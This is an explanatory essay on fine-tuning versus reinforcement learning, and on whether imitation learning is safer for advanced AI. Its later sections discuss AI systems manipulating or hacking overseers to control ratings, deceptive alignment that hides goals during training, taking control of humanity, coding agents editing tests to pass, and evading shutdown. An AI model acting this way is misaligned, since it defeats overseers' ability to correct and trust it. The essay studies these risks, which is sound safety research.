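Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the network assigns probabilities of 50% to "4", 9% to "8", 1% to "0" and 40% to "9". The Closest policy that is always correct answers "4" 83% of the time, "8" 15% and "0" 2%, and its divergence from the network's original policy is 0.51 nats. SFT data that labels every even digit "0" is also correct, but a policy that copies those labels has a divergence of 4.6 nats.

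Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect policy closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. The proof measures closeness using the KL divergence with the new policy first, although the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence with the original model first. This difference may not matter much, since the divergence used in the proof also explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem.

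If forgetting depends on how close the trained network stays to the original, SFT with the right labels should forget as little as reinforcement learning does. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate such labels for a realistic language task, but SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

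### Own samples or wrong answers?

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a study by Lai and colleagues that attributes reinforcement learning's better retention of old abilities to its use of wrong answers. To test the two differences separately, Shenfeld's team ran four methods on the chemistry questions. Training on the model's own fresh answers (on-policy data) preserved old abilities whether or not the method used the wrong ones. Training on outside answers did not preserve them, even when the method also made outside examples of wrong answers less likely. This is direct evidence that on-policy data matters, though it comes from one task.

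Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game), then tested it on the other two, as well as on mathematics and safety. SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model caused the most forgetting. A low learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well, even after more passes through the data. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot little, and removing the KL penalty made no difference except when Llama was trained on following instructions.

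Lambert discusses these findings under the heading of implicit regularisation, meaning that a method keeps a model close to its starting point although nothing in the objective requires it. The most likely cause of this effect is on-policy data.

The result seems to conflict with how forward and reverse KL normally behave, but SFT minimises forward KL on data that contains only the new task, so the objective does not reward covering old behaviour. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve that had to move from the old task to the new one, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the policy had one curve for each task, SFT took probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact. A large language model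 is probably more like the second case because it has many separate skills.

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the *original* model had written. By the argument above, these answers come from the closest perfect policy, yet SFT on them still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is probably because the dataset is finite, so repeated training at a high learning rate fits its particular answers and moves the model past the distribution they came from. New samples would correct this drift, and generating new answers at the start of each pass was enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

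Both studies used automatic checks as rewards, which may have made reinforcement learning seem to change the model less than RLHF does. Once every attempt passes the check, the reward cannot rise any further and the policy stops changing. A reward model can nearly always score one answer above another, so the policy keeps changing until the KL penalty or the end of training stops it. The penalty may therefore matter more in RLHF than it did in these studies. Chen and colleagues list Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT among the reports of forgetting after training on human preferences.

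### What this means for distillation

On-policy distillation should share some of this resistance to forgetting, because the student learns from its own text. But it doesn't guarantee that the student stays close to the original model. A reward for correctness allows any correct answer, including the one closest to what the student already does. A teacher specifies the probability of every token, so if training succeeds completely, the student acts like the teacher on the training prompts, however far that is from the original model.

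The choice of teacher therefore matters. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own base model are likely to be close to it, while an unrelated model may not be. This would fit Hou and colleagues' finding that solutions from a model's own reinforcement learning run were better training material than those from a larger model.

Developers can also adapt ordinary demonstrations to the student. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that replace an expert's solution with the student's own when the student can already solve the problem. When it can't, the student rewrites the expert's solution in its own way.

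### SFT before reinforcement learning

SFT can supply the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. If SFT raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 57%.

In Chu and colleagues' card game, reinforcement learning failed completely without SFT because the base model rambled and the checker could find no answer to score. Lin and colleagues overcame this problem with only ten SFT updates. Stronger base models may not need SFT. The Olmo models trained without it solved 94–97% of school mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 49–61% in a single attempt. The Think model solved 93% in a single attempt.

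Too much SFT is also harmful. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not fix a model after excessive SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule whatever the prompt said. If every attempt the model samples repeats the same mistake, reinforcement learning has no better attempt to reinforce. Staying close to the starting policy doesn't help either if SFT has already damaged that policy.

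Yu and colleagues describe SFT methods that avoid this by leaving some probability on alternative answers, even if the model then copies its training examples less exactly. Other methods combine SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage, using SFT on problems where every attempt fails and reinforcement learning on those the model can sometimes solve.

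## Whether imitation is safer for very capable systems

An AI system that plans or persuades better than people might raise its score in ways its judges don't notice. A system that copies people isn't trained to raise a score, so some researchers think imitation would be a safer way to train very capable systems. This would help only if the system imitated people closely and was capable enough that developers would prefer it to one trained by reinforcement learning.

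### Mimicry and approval

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, compared two kinds of system in a series of blog posts. A *mimic* predicts what its user would do and does the same. An *approval-seeker* chooses the action that a human overseer would rate most highly. *In defense of maximization* describes a version of the approval-seeker in which the overseer reviews a small share of the proposed actions before the system carries them out, and the system chooses every action as though the overseer might review it. RLHF is similar, but a reward model replaces most of the reviews.

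In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano argues that approval-seeking suits systems too weak to fool the overseer, while mimicry suits systems powerful enough to copy people successfully. But a real system is likely to be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others, so it may be able to manipulate an overseer before it can imitate one. Wen and colleagues' models, which learned to get paid evaluators to accept wrong answers, are a small example.

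A manipulative approval-seeker's highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or an argument that exploits errors in human reasoning. In an extreme case, viewing a proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and give the system control of the ratings. Christiano didn't consider these problems fatal, because other AI systems could help the overseer. Equally capable systems could point out misunderstandings and argue for alternatives, and slightly weaker systems could look for faults in the rating process before it starts. *Learn policies or goals?* applies this idea to systems much smarter than their overseers. The overseer doesn't have to judge such a system alone, as long as the overseer and an AI assistant can judge it together.

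A mimic has the advantage that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but only if it can copy its user well. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example in which it can't. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds, and the pile collapses in 5% of attempts. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. The user would like the robot to succeed slowly, but no demonstration shows this. The robot can match the person's behaviour only by failing. If it always fails, its reverse KL divergence from the person is $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that, so the best mimic by this measure fails every time. Forward KL, which behaviour cloning minimises, is infinite whatever the robot does, so it can't distinguish better behaviour from worse.

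### Meeting halfway

Christiano's solution is for the demonstrator to adapt to the imitator, in a game with three players:

- **Hugh**, a person, always completes the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his performance look like Arthur's.
- **Arthur**, the AI system in training, tries to produce a performance that looks like Hugh's.
- **Eva**, another AI system, guesses which performance is whose. Eva gains a point for a right guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and Arthur's score is the reverse.

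In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon learn that a fast success comes from Hugh. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, giving Arthur a success it can copy. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. If Eva treats the star as a sign of a human player, Arthur may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. Hugh can prevent this by ignoring the stars.

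The game assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. Hugh always succeeds, so Eva can identify Arthur whenever he fails. If she can't tell them apart, Arthur must be completing the task. Arthur can learn any behavior that both players can produce, which Christiano calls their intersection. This may be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, their intersection includes no way to move.

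The game does not reward Arthur for its effects on the outside world. Hugh would be very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a catastrophic action would also reveal Arthur to Eva, if Eva can recognise it as catastrophic. The game is a lot of work for Hugh, who has to understand what gives him away. Developers could reduce that work by playing the game on only a few decisions and having Arthur treat every decision as one that might count.

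Hugh could also use AI assistants when he demonstrates, which might let Arthur exceed unaided human ability. Christiano was less sure this would work for mimicry than for approval-seeking.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Two of the designers of the imitator that asks for help have since made a broader case for imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

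1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to distinguish from one.
4. An advanced system trained to imitate people will probably imitate them well.

Imitation training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, so its proponents think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to explain in detail how the training fails.

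A low training loss does not establish the fourth premise. Suppose an imitator matches people perfectly except that it tries to seize control in one run out of a million. Its forward KL divergence from people is about a millionth of a nat per run, which no developer would notice. But a takeover would require a long series of well-chosen actions, which random copying errors wouldn't produce. Something inside the imitator would have to plan them. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for how an imitator might go wrong, most of which involve such a planner.

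### Could an imitator acquire its own goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a system that predicts people could try to take control of humanity. To predict a person well, the system has to decide what to think about, and the part that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so this part would try to take control of the world's resources and use them to improve its predictions.

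Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that this subroutine would have no reason to model its choices as affecting the outside world. A model in which its choices affect only the rest of the computation accounts for everything that has happened so far, and it is simpler than one in which they also affect events on Earth.

One objection is that a system that predicts people must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning subroutine also has to predict the effects of choices it won't make. A description of the actual Earth doesn't contain those effects, so the subroutine would need an extra rule connecting each possible choice to a physical change in the computer.

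This reply works best when the imitator learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, because its output then can't affect the next training example. It is weaker if developers keep training the imitator on new conversations with users. The imitator's earlier answers would influence those conversations, so a subroutine could learn that some answers make users easier to predict.

David Krueger argued in 2019 that "win the game" is a simpler description than "play the game as this person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might infer that its demonstrators acted optimally, and then act optimally itself. For many goals, the optimal plan could begin with taking control of humanity so that nothing gets in the way.

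Cohen and Hutter reply that the demonstrations contradict this explanation. People sometimes spend hours on a paper's wording, but nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure a paper turned out well. The recorded actions may happen to be optimal in a few situations, but the learner has to explain the whole dataset, and a rule that people act like people everywhere is simpler than one with exceptions for those situations. A neural network might still learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, but that would matter mainly if developers deployed it too early.

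Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment* in 2019. In the version that Cohen and Hutter consider, a network contains a subroutine that has its own goal and recognises that the network is in training. The subroutine makes the network imitate people so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal once developers deploy the network. During training, such a network would look just like an honest imitator. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen, and their examples involved reinforcement learning.

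Cohen and Hutter first object that the subroutine in an imitator would need to believe that the world continues after the next training update, and that its present output affects its own future parameters. Neither of these unusual beliefs helps to predict what a person will do next. This objection seems weaker for language models, because their training text includes explanations of how developers train language models. But a model can know these facts without having a goal that depends on them.

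Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the subroutine couldn't protect itself from training. Since the network predicts people accurately, some part of it must compute what a person would do. The deceptive subroutine contributes only by approving that part's answer every time, which is trivial. Because training adjusts parameters in whatever direction improves the predictions, it would tend to replace the approval with a constant "yes" and reuse the subroutine's parameters for something more helpful. If the subroutine withheld its approval, the predictions would get worse and training would change it anyway.

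The argument is more complicated if the subroutine and the imitating part share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns both to label images and to recognise musicians from recordings. If training continues on images alone, the network gradually loses its ability to recognise musicians. They accept that the comparison is not conclusive, because the loss depends on the network's design.

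People plan, so a planner can help a system predict them, and training would not remove a planner that helps. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree that such a system needs to simulate human planning, which is often a little lazy, but see no reason for it to contain an optimal planner. They add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, a subroutine can work out which emails a person would send to get some computers built without sending them.

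They also discuss a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen in which a model comes to treat its own recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story by taking over the world. They reply that human authors can write such a plot but can't come up with a plan that would work, so a model that imitates humans couldn't either. In this argument, the imitator is safe because its abilities are limited, not because it has human motives.

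### What people would do with total control

Matthew Barnett made the same distinction about the main argument in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Vasco Grilo (2024) had posted extracts from *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. He argued that nobody has taken total control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which doesn't show that nobody would want to. There are no data on how people behave with that much power, so an imitator that acquired it would have nothing to copy. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that they would become so powerful. He considered this a poor basis for safety in the long run.

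Grilo replied that very few people want to control humanity, since an extra dollar matters less to someone already rich. Grilo also argued that people tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same, and that many other imitators would limit what any one of them could do. Barnett was less confident about human motives. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

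Both thought that most people would not choose extinction, but an imitator could keep people alive and still rule them. Barnett's objection therefore weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't take control more than it weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't let humanity die out.

Geoffrey Miller objected that an imitator could copy people who want mass death, such as some religious extremists. Grilo answered that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models, and gave Gemini's cost as $630 million. That answer is reasonable if extremists would have to build their own model, but a model trained on text by millions of people has already learned from some who are malicious.

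Suppose that one in 10,000 of these writers is malicious. If the prompt gives no evidence about whom to imitate, a good imitator should act maliciously in about one run in 10,000, or 100 runs in a million. If the prompt contains text that a malicious writer would be 1,000 times as likely to produce, the share of malicious runs rises to about 9%. Further training can have a similar effect, as the emergent misalignment experiments showed. Developers of a system that runs millions of times would therefore have to choose whom it imitates, even if very few people would do something terrible.

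### The capability cost of pure imitation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that imitation is unlikely to remain competitive in the long term because even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. When imitators do outperform people, the paper attributes this mainly to faster, more reliable execution. It suggests that imitators might still be useful as assistants in safety research.

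*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people in its training data. It proposes instead asking a predictive model what people would produce under conditions that have not yet occurred. The model could then predict the work of people more capable than any in that data, but it could not predict work beyond the ability of any conceivable person.

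These limits have exceptions. Some of the chess models outplayed everyone they had learned from, and Christiano argued that demonstrators with AI assistants could far exceed normal human performance. In both cases, though, the imitator's ability comes from its demonstrators and their tools, and pure imitation gives it no way to keep improving on its own.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI system can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about particular outcomes, which he calls consequentialism. He accepts that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy aren't. But he thinks that a system that searches for the best way to achieve an outcome will be ruthless unless developers find a way to prevent it, and that artificial superintelligence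 (ASI) requires such a search.

To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone demonstrating it to them. To make comparable progress, the models would have to keep learning, and some process would have to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this process must depend on results, or errors would accumulate. Over the centuries, human data would account for less and less of what the models had learned.

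A developer who uses only imitation would therefore give up this kind of progress, but if they added open-ended learning, they could no longer rely on Cohen and Hutter's argument. For example, a van that learned from careful drivers and then kept learning to arrive sooner would gradually stop driving like them.

One reader objected that people also learn from results, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, so a good enough imitator might copy both the learning and the restraint. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an area of mathematics, but he didn't think it could imitate the learning in between well enough to learn a subject missing from its training data.

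### How much danger does reinforcement learning add?

The main argument against reinforcement learning is that it strengthens whatever earns reward, including lies to the judge. Cohen and Hutter therefore contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents and think lighter rules might be enough for imitators. Reward-seeking grew in o3 during reinforcement learning, which is evidence for this concern.

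But the term "reinforcement learning" covers methods with very different risks. The danger depends on what earns reward and on how far training can move the policy. If a coding agent earns reward only when the final tests pass, it can succeed by any means, including changing the tests. Rewarding each step that a good engineer would approve gives the agent much less freedom and makes the training closer to imitation.

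A short training run will probably not reinforce a trick that the policy almost never tries, but a longer run may first make related behaviour more common, which makes the policy more likely to try the trick.

Avoiding reinforcement learning could also carry risks. If imitation makes a model less useful, developers may need a more capable model to do the same work, and that model could do more harm if something went wrong. Someone else could also apply reinforcement learning to it later. A fair comparison would be between two equally useful systems rather than two versions of the same model.

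*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to express power-seeking reasoning. The researchers gave 76 tasks to 16 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved at successive stages of training, including reinforcement learning based on automatic checks of the model's answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

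| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final model gave fewer such answers than the SFT model. On 13 tasks only the SFT model's answer contained the reasoning, and on 3 tasks only the final model's did. In a preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training.

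This is evidence against reinforcement learning steadily making models more inclined to seek power, but the exact figures are uncertain. A second judge model's ratings matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the model's reasoning. The tasks measured what the model wrote rather than what it would do with real power. The SFT stage used reasoning examples from other models, so the 25% figure doesn't show how a model trained only to imitate people would behave.

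### What experiments could settle

In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes describes an experiment that could test whether an imitator can keep learning. Researchers would train a language model on text with everything related to linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask the model questions that go beyond the textbooks.

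Byrnes predicted that the model would fail because its parameters don't change as it reads, so it has to work out the unfamiliar ideas again at every token. It also has a fixed number of layers in which to do this, and it has to understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors. Another participant replied that the model could write simpler explanations for itself and build on those. Byrnes thought these notes would be just as unintelligible to the model as the textbooks.

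The participant suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write more useful notes, so what a success in the experiment showed would depend on how the model had been trained. Byrnes's dilemma would be much weaker if the model succeeded after imitation alone, but if it needed reinforcement learning to succeed, that would support his claim that open-ended learning has to depend on results.

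Researchers could also partly test Cohen and Hutter's reply about deceptive alignment. They could plant a subroutine with a hidden goal in a network, continue training the network to imitate people, and measure whether the subroutine fades. This would show whether training removes such a subroutine, but not whether one would arise on its own. Researchers could measure how much danger reinforcement learning adds by training pairs of equally useful models with different amounts of it and comparing how often each model deceives its overseers.

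No safe experiment can show what an imitator would do with total control over humanity. Researchers can give a system more power in simulations, but a capable system might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

Cohen and colleagues note that leading language models already combine the two methods, with reinforcement learning applied to a purely predictive model. The argument that imitators are safe covers only that initial predictive model.
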